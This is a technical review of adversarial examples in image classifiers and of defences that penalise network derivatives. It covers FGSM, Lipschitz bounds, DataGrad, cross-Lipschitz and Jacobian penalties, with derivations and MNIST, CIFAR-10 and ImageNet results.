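Adversarial examples got their name from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest perturbation r that would make the network output l. Solving this exactly is infeasible, so they minimised

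c‖r‖ + L(x + r, l)

with every pixel of x + r held between 0 and 1, and searched for a value of c that gave a small r with the wrong label. For the minimisation they used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates curvature from successive gradients.

The search succeeded on every image tested. It found hard-to-see changes that made AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, classify assorted photographs as ostriches. The root-mean-square change per pixel averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, less than 2 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image.

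Random noise was far less harmful than adversarial changes. A sigmoid network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassified every MNIST training image after adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel. Gaussian noise of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%. The adversarial changes also worked on other networks, though less often. Images altered to fool one network fooled a second one, trained on the other half of MNIST, 5.9% of the time. This rose to 43% when the perturbations were scaled up to 0.1.

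Biggio, Corona and colleagues found the same weakness independently while working on computer security, in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013). Their attack is essentially PGD applied to a classifier's score for "malicious". *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that attacks on spam filters are even older.

Biggio and colleagues tried their gradient-descent attack on a detector of malicious PDF files that counted keywords, where the attacker could add keywords but not remove any. A linear support vector machine, which thresholds a weighted sum of the counts, missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. Neural networks seemed much more robust. They traced this to flat regions of the network's output, where the gradient is close to zero and the descent stops after a few steps. They then added a term that pulled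 the search towards typical legitimate files, and the attack succeeded on the neural networks far more often. The neural networks' apparent robustness was an early case of gradient masking, and it occurred without any deliberate defence.

### Multiplying the layers' norms

Szegedy and colleagues offered a partial explanation based on the Lipschitz constant of each layer. A ReLU layer computes max(0, Wx + b). Taking the maximum with zero never increases the distance between two points, so the layer stretches a difference by at most ‖W‖₂. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, does not increase distances either. For a network built from such layers,

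‖f(x + r) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖r‖₂

The matrix W of a convolutional layer is enormous, but a convolution acts on each spatial frequency separately (or, with a stride above 1, on small groups of frequencies). A Fourier transform of the filters therefore gives one small matrix per frequency, and the largest spectral norm among them is the norm of the layer. For AlexNet they obtained these bounds:

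| Layer | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 |

The product is about 790,000, even without AlexNet's contrast-normalisation layers, which have their own bounds. With this constant, a margin of 10 guarantees that the answer stays the same only for perturbations shorter than 10 / (√2 · 790,000), or about 0.000009.

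Szegedy and colleagues warned that a large upper bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small one rules them out given a sufficient margin. The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far too high because the next layer may shrink the direction that one layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer multiplies two components by 10 and 0.1, and the second multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has spectral norm 10, so the bound is 100, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

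*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) used a different method on another trained copy of AlexNet and reported an upper bound of 2,510 on the Lipschitz constant and an empirical estimate of 0.0073. For the deeper GoogLeNet, the two figures were 9.7 × 10¹² and 0.048. The Lipschitz constant is a maximum over all inputs, so empirical estimates tend to be too low, and the true value presumably lies between the two figures.

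Szegedy and colleagues suggested that penalising each layer's Lipschitz bound during training might improve generalisation, but they did not test this. The product of the layers' bounds can grow exponentially with depth, as *Parseval Networks* (2017) points out, so deep networks would need such a limit most.

### The linearity explanation

A large bound allows adversarial examples but does not explain why training produces them. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples form extremely improbable pockets scattered densely through the input space, like the rational numbers among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that nearly linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to cause them.

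Take a linear score w · x with n components, and let m be the average absolute weight. An FGSM perturbation changes the score by

ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

This grows with n, even though no component changes by more than ε. Many networks are close to linear by design, because linear units are easier to train. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, and so are maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. Designers of sigmoid networks usually try to keep the units in the near-linear middle of their range.

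If this explanation is right, an attack that treats the network as linear should work, and it did. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM produced a 99.9% error rate on a linear softmax classifier and 89.4% on a maxout network, whose average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. The errors persisted over a wide range of step sizes along the FGSM direction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. The explanation also accounts for some of the transfer between networks. The linear classifier often misclassified images altered to fool the maxout network, and when both erred, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, whose units respond only near a stored point, chose the same wrong class as the maxout network in 54.3% of the cases where both erred.

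Later work found adversarial examples even in networks with random weights, according to *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025), so overfitting cannot be the whole cause.

However, the argument that the change εmn grows with n assumes that m does not shrink. If we double an image's resolution in each direction and average each block of four pixels before applying the original classifier, n becomes four times larger and m four times smaller, so the attack is no stronger. Whether more dimensions make a classifier more vulnerable depends on how the weights and the margin change with n, which the formula alone does not determine.

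Real networks are also less linear than the explanation implies. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites error rates of 63–69% on ImageNet under FGSM for every budget from 2 to 32 pixel steps. If the logits were linear in the input, a perturbation sixteen times as large should have fooled most of the remaining images. A linear approximation works well for finding the direction of a successful attack, but it predicts the effect of a large perturbation much less accurately.

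### The deep contractive network

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, proposed penalising the Jacobian as a defence. They had first tried to clean the input with an autoencoder trained to undo adversarial perturbations, which removed at least 90% of the errors. But the autoencoder and the classifier together form a larger network, and a new attack on that network needed only about half as much distortion as an attack on the classifier alone. They concluded that the final network had to be insensitive to its input.

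The natural objective is the one that the contractive autoencoder uses for a single layer, applied to the whole network:

L + λ‖J‖F

Gu and Rigazio considered this too expensive to compute with standard backpropagation. Instead they penalised the Jacobian of each layer with respect to the layer below it. With hⱼ for the output of layer j, and h₀ = x, the loss becomes

L + Σⱼ λⱼ ‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖F

Each term has a simple formula. In a ReLU layer, the squared norm is the sum of the squared weights into the units active for this input, so the penalty is close to weight decay that ignores inactive units.

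The worry about computation time was reasonable but perhaps exaggerated for MNIST. With only ten classes, training on the exact penalty would have been slow but possible.

The layer-by-layer penalty has the same weakness as the product of norms. In the example with factors of 10 and 0.1, the whole network copies its input, but each layer has a norm of about 10 and incurs a heavy penalty. Small layer norms imply a small J, but many networks with a small J have large layer norms, and the penalty discourages all of them. Hoffman and colleagues therefore describe the layer-by-layer penalty as a stronger constraint on the network's capacity than a penalty on J. Gu and Rigazio themselves acknowledged that it limits capacity.

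They tested it on four MNIST networks with a slightly simplified version of Szegedy's attack:

| Network | Clean error without → with penalty | Distortion needed without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 1.8% → 2.3% | 0.084 → 0.107 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 1.6% → 2.0% | 0.087 → 0.102 |
| Autoencoder features | 2.0% → 2.0% | 0.098 → 0.106 |
| Convolutional | 0.9% → 1.2% | 0.095 → 0.106 |

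The attack still reached 100% error on every network, but the penalty raised the distortion required by 8% to 27%. For the convolutional network, the penalty raised the required distortion by 12% and increased errors on clean images by a third.

Adding Gaussian noise to the input and hidden layers during training achieved much of this gain without any penalty term. For the network with layers of 200 units, it gave a distortion of 0.099 at the same 2.0% error, against 0.102 for the deep contractive network. One would expect this from Bishop's result that training with small noise penalises the Jacobian.

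Others soon objected to the loss of accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in the same month that no model had yet resisted adversarial perturbations while keeping state-of-the-art accuracy on clean inputs. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, also objected that the method slows training. Hoffman and colleagues cite Papernot and colleagues for the loss of clean accuracy, and Carlini and Wagner for the view that the gain in robustness is marginal. Gu and Rigazio's own figures support both objections, at least for the layer-by-layer version, but do not show what a penalty on the full Jacobian would have achieved.

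### One-step adversarial training as a gradient penalty

Goodfellow and colleagues took a different approach and trained on the perturbed images. Szegedy and colleagues had already done this with some success, but running L-BFGS for every image was slow. FGSM needs only one gradient, so Goodfellow and colleagues could generate fresh examples at every training step. Their loss was

½ L(x) + ½ L(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL))

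Adversarial training reduced the maxout network's error under FGSM with ε = 0.25 from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random changes of ±0.25 to each pixel instead left that error at 86.2%. Adversarial training also reduced error on clean inputs from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to about 0.78% with a larger network.

This looks unrelated to derivative penalties, but Lyu and colleagues showed that it is closely connected to them. Write g for ∇ₓL and replace L(x + δ) by its linear approximation L(x) + g · δ. The attacker must then maximise g · δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. By Hölder's inequality,

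g · δ ≤ ‖g‖q ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε‖g‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

For p strictly between 1 and infinity, the perturbation with components

δₘ = ε · sign(gₘ) · (|gₘ| / ‖g‖q)^(q−1)

has length exactly ε and reaches this limit. The cases p = 1 and p = ∞ follow by taking limits. So

max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of [L(x) + g · δ] = L(x) + ε‖g‖q

The worst case of the linearised loss is the ordinary loss plus ε times the dual norm of its gradient. For an input with two components and g = (3, −4), the three common budgets give:

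| Budget | Worst perturbation | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (ε, −ε) | ε‖g‖₁ = 7ε |
| ℓ2 | (0.6ε, −0.8ε) | ε‖g‖₂ = 5ε |
| ℓ1 | (0, −ε) | ε‖g‖∞ = 4ε |

The first row is FGSM.

One more step is necessary before we can equate the two training methods. Adversarial training treats δ as fixed when it updates the weights, while a penalty also takes account of how g changes with the weights. To first order the updates are nevertheless the same. Let u = δ/ε be the worst direction. The derivative of ‖g‖q with respect to g is u, so for any weight w

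∂/∂w [L(x) + ε‖g‖q] = ∂L/∂w + ε Σₘ uₘ · ∂²L/∂xₘ∂w

The right-hand side is also the first-order expansion of ∂L/∂w at the perturbed input x + εu. To first order, training only on FGSM examples is therefore equivalent to training with the penalty ε‖∇ₓL‖₁. Goodfellow's half-and-half loss corresponds to a penalty half as strong. The mixed derivatives are the same as in double backpropagation, with u in place of g, but adversarial training gets their effect without computing second derivatives.

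Lyu and colleagues believed theirs was the first general method to penalise the loss gradient in complex models, although double backpropagation was already 24 years old.

The equivalence is only as good as the linear approximation. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, write the missing part explicitly:

L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + ε‖g‖q + ω(ε)

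Here ω(ε) is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds its linear approximation, over all inputs and all perturbations within the budget ε. At ε = 0.25, where FGSM moves each pixel by a quarter of its range, ω(ε) may well be the largest term.

Logistic regression shows the difference exactly, because its score is linear and FGSM finds the true worst case. For an input with margin s, the worst-case loss is

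log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − s))

The linearised loss can be far smaller, as it was in the 784-pixel example. Both shrink towards zero as s grows. Goodfellow and colleagues contrast this with ordinary ℓ1 weight decay, which adds ‖w‖₁ to the loss regardless of the margin. They found weight decay much harder to use. On the first layer of a maxout network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large and left the training error above 5%.

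In their experiments, Lyu and colleagues mostly used the ℓ2 version, and trained on perturbed inputs instead of computing the penalty. This improved clean accuracy slightly more than training with FGSM did. A maxout network reached 0.78% error on MNIST, against 0.84% with FGSM and 0.94% with neither. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network's error fell from 12.93% to 12.28%.

Their evidence on robustness is much weaker, because they tested the trained networks only with Gaussian noise, which does not measure resistance to an attack. Under noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, their training reduced the MNIST maxout network's error rate from 2.42% to 1.29%, and the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 16.88% to 16.80%. They reasoned that adversarial examples would rarely arise by chance and that concern about them was somewhat overcautious. This is a fair point about natural noise, but it does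 not address a deliberate attacker.

### DataGrad

Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, approached the equivalence from the other side. They started from a penalty λR(∇ₓL), where R is either the ℓ1 norm or the squared ℓ2 norm, and looked for an inexpensive way to train with it. Their method, DataGrad, replaces the mixed second derivatives with a finite difference:

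1. Compute g = ∇ₓL and the ordinary weight gradient by backpropagation.
2. Compute v, the derivative of R with respect to g. This is sign(g) for the ℓ1 norm and 2g for the squared ℓ2 norm.
3. Form the perturbed input x′ = x + φv, where φ is a small number.
4. Compute the weight gradient again at x′, subtract the first one and divide by φ.

Adding λ times this result to the ordinary gradient gives the update direction

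(1 − λ/φ) · ∂L(x)/∂w + (λ/φ) · ∂L(x′)/∂w

With the ℓ1 norm, x′ is an FGSM example with budget φ. Setting λ = φ removes the first term and leaves only training on adversarial examples, while λ = φ/2 gives Goodfellow's half-and-half mixture. Ororbia and colleagues show in the same way that several other methods of 2015 are special cases. They regard the deep contractive network as approximating the same idea, although its penalty applies to layer outputs rather than the loss.

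They trained networks with three hidden layers on MNIST and attacked each with its own FGSM examples. These are the accuracies:

| Training | Clean | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 97.99% | 49.06% | 10.83% |
| ℓ1 weight decay | 98.41% | 71.69% | 30.05% |
| DataGrad, ℓ1 norm | 98.83% | 94.41% | 83.74% |

Unlike the deep contractive network, DataGrad improved clean accuracy as well. Against FGSM examples made for the unregularised network at ε = 0.1, the best accuracy of its squared-ℓ2 version was 19.84%, compared with 94.27% for the ℓ1 version. In theory, the ℓ1 norm should do better because it is the dual of ℓ∞, but the test exaggerates its advantage because the researchers searched the same range of λ for both versions. The same λ gives a much weaker penalty with the squared ℓ2 norm. For 784 gradient entries of 0.00067 each, the ℓ1 norm is 0.53 and the squared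 ℓ2 norm is 0.00035, about 1,500 times smaller.

The ℓ1 network did better against examples made for the unregularised network (94.27%) than against examples made for it (83.74%). If gradient masking were severe, one would expect the reverse, because the network's own gradients would be a poor guide for the attack. This is mild evidence against severe masking, but both attacks took only a single step.

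## 2017–2019: penalties on the whole network's Jacobian

Gu and Rigazio had wanted to penalise the Jacobian of the whole network but settled for penalising each layer's Jacobian separately. Between 2017 and 2019, several groups trained networks with penalties on the derivatives of all the outputs with respect to the input. The first group, like the researchers of the 1990s, wanted better accuracy on new data, while most of the later ones wanted resistance to attacks.

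### A generalisation bound that depends on the Jacobian

Sokolić and colleagues derived a bound on the generalisation error, which is the difference between a network's error rate on its training set and its expected error rate on new inputs. Suppose every training input is correctly classified and lies farther than γ from the decision boundary, and the set of possible inputs is covered with balls of radius γ/2. Two inputs in the same ball are at most γ apart, so the network gives a new input the same class as any training input in its ball. The network can therefore misclassify a new input only if the ball contains no training example of that input's true class, which becomes rare as the training set grows.

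If the inputs lie on a k-dimensional surface that (A/ρ)ᵏ balls of radius ρ can cover, for some constant A, then with probability at least 1 − δ

generalisation error ≤ √( K · 2ᵏ⁺¹ · (A/γ)ᵏ · log 2 / m ) + √( 2 log(1/δ) / m )

for K classes and m training examples. The Jacobian enters through γ. The distance from a training input to the boundary is at least the margin divided by √2 times the largest spectral norm of J within that distance. (The paper has √2 where its own proof needs 1/√2, so its printed bound on the distance is twice too large.)

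This bound does not include the network's depth or width. An earlier bound for ReLU networks doubled with every added layer, even if the product of the weight matrices' Frobenius norms stayed the same. But the new bound is much too loose to predict an error rate. With k = 10, ten classes, A/γ = 10 and 50,000 training examples, its first term is about 53,000, while an error rate cannot exceed 1.

The theory suggests limiting the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian J in a neighbourhood of each training input. To simplify this, Sokolić and colleagues evaluated J only at the training inputs, and they used the Frobenius norm because differentiating the spectral norm requires a singular value decomposition. Their penalty is the average of ‖J(xᵢ)‖F² over the training inputs, where the network function being differentiated includes the softmax.

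On MNIST, the exact penalty increased training time per batch tenfold, from 0.003 to 0.030 seconds. The experiments on residual networks, whose blocks of layers add their input to their output, used an approximation that picks one class at random for each example and penalises the gradient of that class's output with respect to each layer's input. This added only 58% to the training time on ImageNet.

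| Task | Training images | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 94.00% | 96.03% |
| MNIST | 50,000 | 99.10% | 99.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 60.86% | 66.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 87.44% | 88.95% |
| ImageNet, no augmentation | full set | 28.29% | 35.69% |
| ImageNet, with augmentation | full set | 46.75% | 47.51% |

The MNIST baseline used weight decay and the CIFAR-10 baseline used batch normalisation, which rescales activations by their averages over a batch. The penalty helped most when data were scarce. On ImageNet, augmenting the data with randomly cropped and recoloured copies of the images removed most of the penalty's advantage. Sokolić and colleagues did not test the networks against attacks.

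One of their measurements bears on whether a small Jacobian at the training points implies a small Jacobian nearby. They trained networks of two to five layers on 5,000 MNIST images, with normalised weights and no Jacobian penalty. In deeper networks, the Jacobian's maximum spectral norm was smaller over the training inputs but larger over the test inputs. They used the first result to explain the deeper networks' better accuracy. The second is a concern for robustness, because an attacker would perturb test images.

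### The Jacobian norm and test error

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, looked for the same connection across a very large number of trained networks that differed in width, depth, activation function, initialisation, optimiser, learning rate and batch size. They found that sensitivity measures, including the Jacobian norm, correlated with generalisation. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) similarly argues that methods which improve generalisation also reduce output sensitivity.

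The correlation has clear exceptions, and a lower norm can accompany worse accuracy even on clean images. Hoffman and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Dropout raised the network's accuracy from 76.8% to 80.7%, but it also raised the average Jacobian norm from 115 to 184. When they used a Jacobian penalty instead of dropout, the norm fell to 4.0 and the accuracy to 75.4%.

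### Penalising the differences between logits

The theorem of Hein and Andriushchenko guarantees that the class stays the same for any perturbation smaller than a certain radius, which depends on the gradients of the gaps between logits. They therefore penalised those gradients directly. Their cross-Lipschitz penalty for one input is

Ω = (1/K²) Σₗ Σₘ ‖∇zₗ − ∇zₘ‖₂²

and they averaged it over the training inputs. Adding the same function to every logit changes neither the softmax probabilities nor Ω, although it can change ‖J‖F.

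The two penalties are nevertheless closely related. Write gₗ for row l of J and ḡ for the average row. Expanding the squares gives

Σₗ Σₘ ‖gₗ − gₘ‖₂² = 2K Σₗ ‖gₗ − ḡ‖₂²

‖J‖F² = Σₗ ‖gₗ − ḡ‖₂² + K‖ḡ‖₂²

So Ω is 2/K times the squared Frobenius norm of J after its average row, ḡ, is subtracted from every row. Subtracting the average row of the network's final weight matrix from every row of that matrix makes ḡ zero without changing any prediction. If nothing else penalises the weights, the squared Jacobian penalty and the cross-Lipschitz penalty therefore have the same best classifiers once λ is adjusted by the factor 2/K. They may still behave differently during training.

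Computing the guarantee requires an upper limit on the length of the gap's gradient throughout a ball of radius R. Hein and Andriushchenko derived one for a network with a single hidden layer of softplus units, which are smooth versions of ReLUs. If a unit has weight vector u, moving the input by at most R changes u · x by at most R‖u‖₂. The slope of a softplus unit increases with its input, so it lies between its values at u · x − R‖u‖₂ and u · x + R‖u‖₂. The squared length of the gap's gradient is a sum over pairs of hidden units, where each term is a fixed coefficient times the slopes of the two units. Using the largest slopes where the coefficient is positive and the smallest where it is negative gives the limit.

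They compared the cross-Lipschitz penalty with weight decay and dropout on networks with 1,024 hidden units, with and without data augmentation or adversarial training. On MNIST the penalty improved the guarantees at similar or better accuracy. The guarantee from the global Lipschitz constant averaged 0.69 times the local one without regularisation and 0.21 times with the penalty. This suggests that the penalty made the function much flatter around the data than elsewhere. The comparison is better evidence of this than gradients measured at single points, because the local Lipschitz bound applies to every point in the ball.

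The results were weaker on other data. On CIFAR-10, the guarantees were not significantly better than with the other regularisers. On a dataset of German traffic signs, dropout gave much better accuracy and similar resistance to attack.

Hein and Andriushchenko also trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, for which they could not compute a guarantee. Fooling it took perturbations two to three times as large as with weight decay or dropout, but its accuracy was slightly lower and training took ten times as long. Their attack found the smallest perturbation that would fool a linear approximation of the network while keeping all pixels between 0 and 1, then adjusted the target gap between class scores until it reached the decision boundary. Such an attack gives only an upper bound on the true distance to the boundary.

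### The input-gradient penalty

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) returned to double backpropagation to train networks that resist attacks and whose input gradients help people understand the predictions. Computer vision researchers often smooth these gradients before displaying them because the raw ones look noisy. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) points out that smoothing can hide real sensitivity to background pixels, which an attack would exploit. It proposes training the network itself to have smoother gradients.

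The defended networks resisted adversarial examples made to fool other networks, across several attacks, architectures and datasets. This result is harder to attribute to gradient masking, since the attacker never uses the defended network's gradients. But it does not show how well the network would resist perturbations designed specifically for it. Ross and Doshi-Velez also made adversarial examples for the defended networks, and these fooled the other networks equally well. Human subjects rated the resulting mistakes as more legitimate, presumably because the altered images had begun to look like the wrong class.

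Varga and colleagues found that the input-gradient penalty needed more careful tuning than their other penalties, probably because it vanishes as the network fits the training data. With 2,000 training images, the best coefficient was 50 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10.

### A Jacobian penalty after normal training

Jakubovitz and Giryes used the Jacobian of the logits as a defence. They trained a network normally and then continued with the loss

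cross-entropy + λ √( Σᵢ ‖J(xᵢ)‖F² )

where the sum runs over the training examples. Training in two stages means that one can also apply the method to an existing network. On MNIST it gave slightly better accuracy than using the penalty from the start (98.44% against 98.35%) and slightly better robustness.

Their main justification is the lower bound on the first-order distance to the decision boundary, margin / (√2 · ‖J‖F). They also argued that a small Jacobian reduces the curvature of the boundary. Earlier work had found that positively curved boundaries make a network easier to fool with a universal perturbation, a single small change that works on most images. For classes 1 and 2, Jakubovitz and Giryes measure the curvature by xᵀ(H₁ − H₂)x, where Hₖ is the Hessian of logit k. They then replace Hₖ by JₖᵀJₖ, where Jₖ is row k of the Jacobian, and obtain

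(J₁x)² − (J₂x)² ≤ ‖J‖F² ‖x‖₂²

This replacement is the weak step in the argument. The matrix JₖᵀJₖ is a common approximation to the Hessian of a squared-error loss. For example, the Hessian of ½zₖ² is JₖᵀJₖ + zₖHₖ, and the approximation drops the second term, which contains the Hₖ that the argument needs. For a linear logit zₖ = w · x, the Hessian is zero, but JₖᵀJₖ is wwᵀ. The same problem affects the paper's MNIST network, which used ReLUs and max-pooling, because its logits are piecewise linear and their Hessians are zero wherever they exist. Its decision boundary bends only where linear pieces meet. A Jacobian penalty might still straighten the boundary, but this argument gives no reason to expect it.

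The experiments do not depend on the curvature argument. Jakubovitz and Giryes ran DeepFool on each test image, divided the length of the perturbation it found by the length of the image, and averaged the results:

| Defence | MNIST accuracy | MNIST perturbation | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.08% | 0.207 | 88.79% | 0.0121 |
| Adversarial training | 99.03% | 0.224 | 88.88% | 0.0123 |
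| Input-gradient penalty | 99.25% | 0.234 | 88.56% | 0.0143 |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.64% | 0.290 | 88.91% | 0.0208 |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 0.342 | 89.16% | 0.0342 |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 98.00% | 0.363 | 88.49% | 0.0603 |

On CIFAR-10 the Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the perturbation that DeepFool needed, and adding adversarial training made it five times as large as for the undefended network. On MNIST the average Jacobian norm at the original inputs fell by a factor of 4.4, but the perturbation grew by a factor of only 1.7. The penalty must also have reduced the margins, or the slope must have increased between the inputs and the decision boundary. The paper's measurements show some increase in slope.

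The table's comparison is somewhat unfair to the alternatives. For MNIST, the input-gradient and cross-Lipschitz networks were trained with their penalties from the start. Applying those penalties after normal training raises their figures to 0.240 and 0.300, but the ranking stays the same. The adversarial training was also weak. It used DeepFool examples, which lie barely beyond the decision boundary. When these made up half of each batch, the MNIST figure was 0.187, lower than the undefended network's.

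Jakubovitz and Giryes also report that the cross-Lipschitz penalty took too long to run on CIFAR-100, which has K = 100 classes, because it involves K(K − 1)/2 differences. The identity above avoids this problem because it computes the penalty from only the K gradients and their average. The Jacobian penalty raised the CIFAR-100 figure from 0.0061 to 0.0155, and to 0.0334 when combined with adversarial training.

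Increasing the penalty weight λ improved robustness only up to a point. On MNIST, robustness peaked at λ = 0.1, and clean accuracy fell to 95.24% at λ = 1. On CIFAR-10, λ = 2 gave a perturbation of 0.0483 at 86.30% accuracy, and λ = 5 made both worse.

Penalising the Jacobian of an earlier layer's output was less effective. With the later weights free to change, the MNIST figure fell from 0.342 for the logits to 0.282 for the layer before them and 0.232 for the layer before that. The later layers can amplify what the penalised layers have shrunk.

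Jakubovitz and Giryes found that penalising the Jacobian at perturbed inputs, or at points where its norm is largest, worked no better than penalising it at the original inputs. This is surprising because the exact bound depends on the maximum norm over a region. They left the explanation to future work.

They also tested two other attacks, FGSM and JSMA. Under FGSM, the Jacobian penalty gave higher accuracy than the alternatives. Under JSMA, which changes the most influential pixels one at a time, it did best on CIFAR-10 but worse than the input-gradient penalty on MNIST. They attribute this to the choice of norm, because JSMA limits the number of changed pixels, while the Frobenius norm controls the effect of a perturbation of a given Euclidean length.

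They did not run PGD, and gradient masking could have inflated the scores under both DeepFool and FGSM.

### Estimating the norm with random projections

Varga and colleagues estimated the Frobenius norm of J with a single backward pass instead of one per class. Hoffman and colleagues later analysed the method and tested it against attacks.

Choose a random vector v with one entry per class and differentiate the single number v · z with respect to the input. The result is vJ, a random combination of the rows of J. If v is uniform on the unit sphere, then

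K · E[ ‖vJ‖₂² ] = ‖J‖F²

where E denotes the average over v and K is the number of classes, which Hoffman and colleagues write as C. To prove this, expand the squared length in terms of the rows gₐ of J:

‖vJ‖₂² = Σₐ Σ_b vₐ v_b (gₐ · g_b)

Flipping the sign of one entry of v leaves the distribution on the sphere unchanged, so vₐv_b averages to zero whenever a and b differ. The squares vₐ² all have the same average by symmetry, and they add up to 1, so each averages 1/K. Only the terms with a = b remain, and

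E[ ‖vJ‖₂² ] = (1/K) Σₐ ‖gₐ‖₂² = ‖J‖F² / K

Multiplying by K proves the identity. For example, if the Jacobian J of a two-class network has rows (3, 0) and (0, 4), and v = (cos θ, sin θ), then the squared length of vJ is 9 cos² θ + 16 sin² θ, which averages 12.5 over θ. Multiplying by K = 2 gives 25, the squared Frobenius norm of J.

Varga and colleagues usually drew the entries of v from a standard normal distribution. Each squared entry then averages 1 instead of 1/K, so the estimate no longer needs the factor K. They named the method SpectReg, for spectral regularisation, although it estimates the Frobenius norm.

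Hoffman and colleagues' algorithm takes a batch of B inputs, their logits and a number n of projections. It works as follows:

1. Set a running total to zero.
2. For each input in the batch, draw K independent standard normal numbers.
3. Divide each vector of K numbers by its length. The normal distribution has no preferred direction, so the result is uniform on the unit sphere.
4. Join the logits of the whole batch into one long vector, do the same with the random vectors, and take the dot product. This gives the sum of v · z over the batch.
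5. Differentiate the sum with respect to the inputs. Each input affects only its own logits, so a single backward pass gives the correct vJ for every input.
6. Multiply the squared length of each vJ by K, divide by nB, and add the results to the running total.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until there have been n projections.
8. Differentiate the total with respect to the weights. This requires the mixed second derivatives familiar from double backpropagation.

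Training then adds λ/2 times the total to the loss. Because v does not depend on the weights, the gradient in step 8 is also correct on average. (Step 5 is not exact for networks that use batch normalisation during training, since each input then affects the logits of the others.)

Equation 8 of the paper, which defines the estimate, omits the factor K that the algorithm includes. For the same λ, implementing the equation gives a penalty that is too weak by a factor of 10 on MNIST and 1,000 on ImageNet.

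A single projection can be far off. Hoffman and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimate, divided by the square of its mean, is at most

2(K − 1) / (K + 2)

For ten classes, the relative variance of a single-projection estimate can reach 1.5, which makes the standard deviation 1.2 times the quantity being estimated. This happens when all the rows of J are parallel. If the rows are orthogonal and equally long, every projection gives the exact answer. Averaging over a batch of 100 similar inputs reduces the relative error to about 12% at most. In the MNIST experiments, one projection gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact penalty.

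Training with one projection took about 1.3 times as long as normal for a small MNIST network and about twice as long for ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10.

### Accuracy and smoothness between the training points

Varga and colleagues measured only accuracy, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With 2,000 MNIST images, the random projection reached 97.79%, against 97.76% for the exact Frobenius norm of the logits' Jacobian and 97.63% for the Jacobian after softmax. With 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, the random projection raised accuracy from 55.63% to 59.24%. On the full CIFAR-10 set with augmentation, it made almost no difference, while the input-gradient penalty raised accuracy from 93.71% to as much as 94.14%, in single runs.

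Their clearest evidence that the penalty also acts between the training points came from a network trained on 100 noisy points from the curve sin(5x). The penalty made the learned function smoother everywhere, and at the best strength the error on the clean curve fell tenfold. Training did not produce a staircase, flat at the training points with jumps between them, although the network was capable of one. They checked this by giving every training point a copy 0.001 away with the same target, and the network fitted this data too. This is reassuring for one dimension, where 100 points leave small gaps, but training images are spread much more thinly across 784 or more dimensions.

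For a ReLU network, the penalty is also awkward to minimise. J does not change when a bias changes slightly, so the penalty's gradient with respect to the biases is zero. The penalty jumps when a change in the weights switches a unit on or off. Varga and colleagues saw no training problems they could attribute to these properties.

### Tests against noise, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack

Hoffman and colleagues used λ = 0.01 on MNIST and compared the penalty with weight decay and dropout:

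| Regulariser | Test accuracy | Average ‖J‖F |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 32.9 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 |
| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 |

The Jacobian penalty reduced the norm thirtyfold without lowering accuracy. Weight decay alone reduced it sevenfold, so comparing the penalty with an unregularised network overstates its benefit over ordinary practice. On digits from a different source, the US Postal Service, accuracy was 83.3% with weight decay, 81.3% with the Jacobian penalty and 80.4% with neither.

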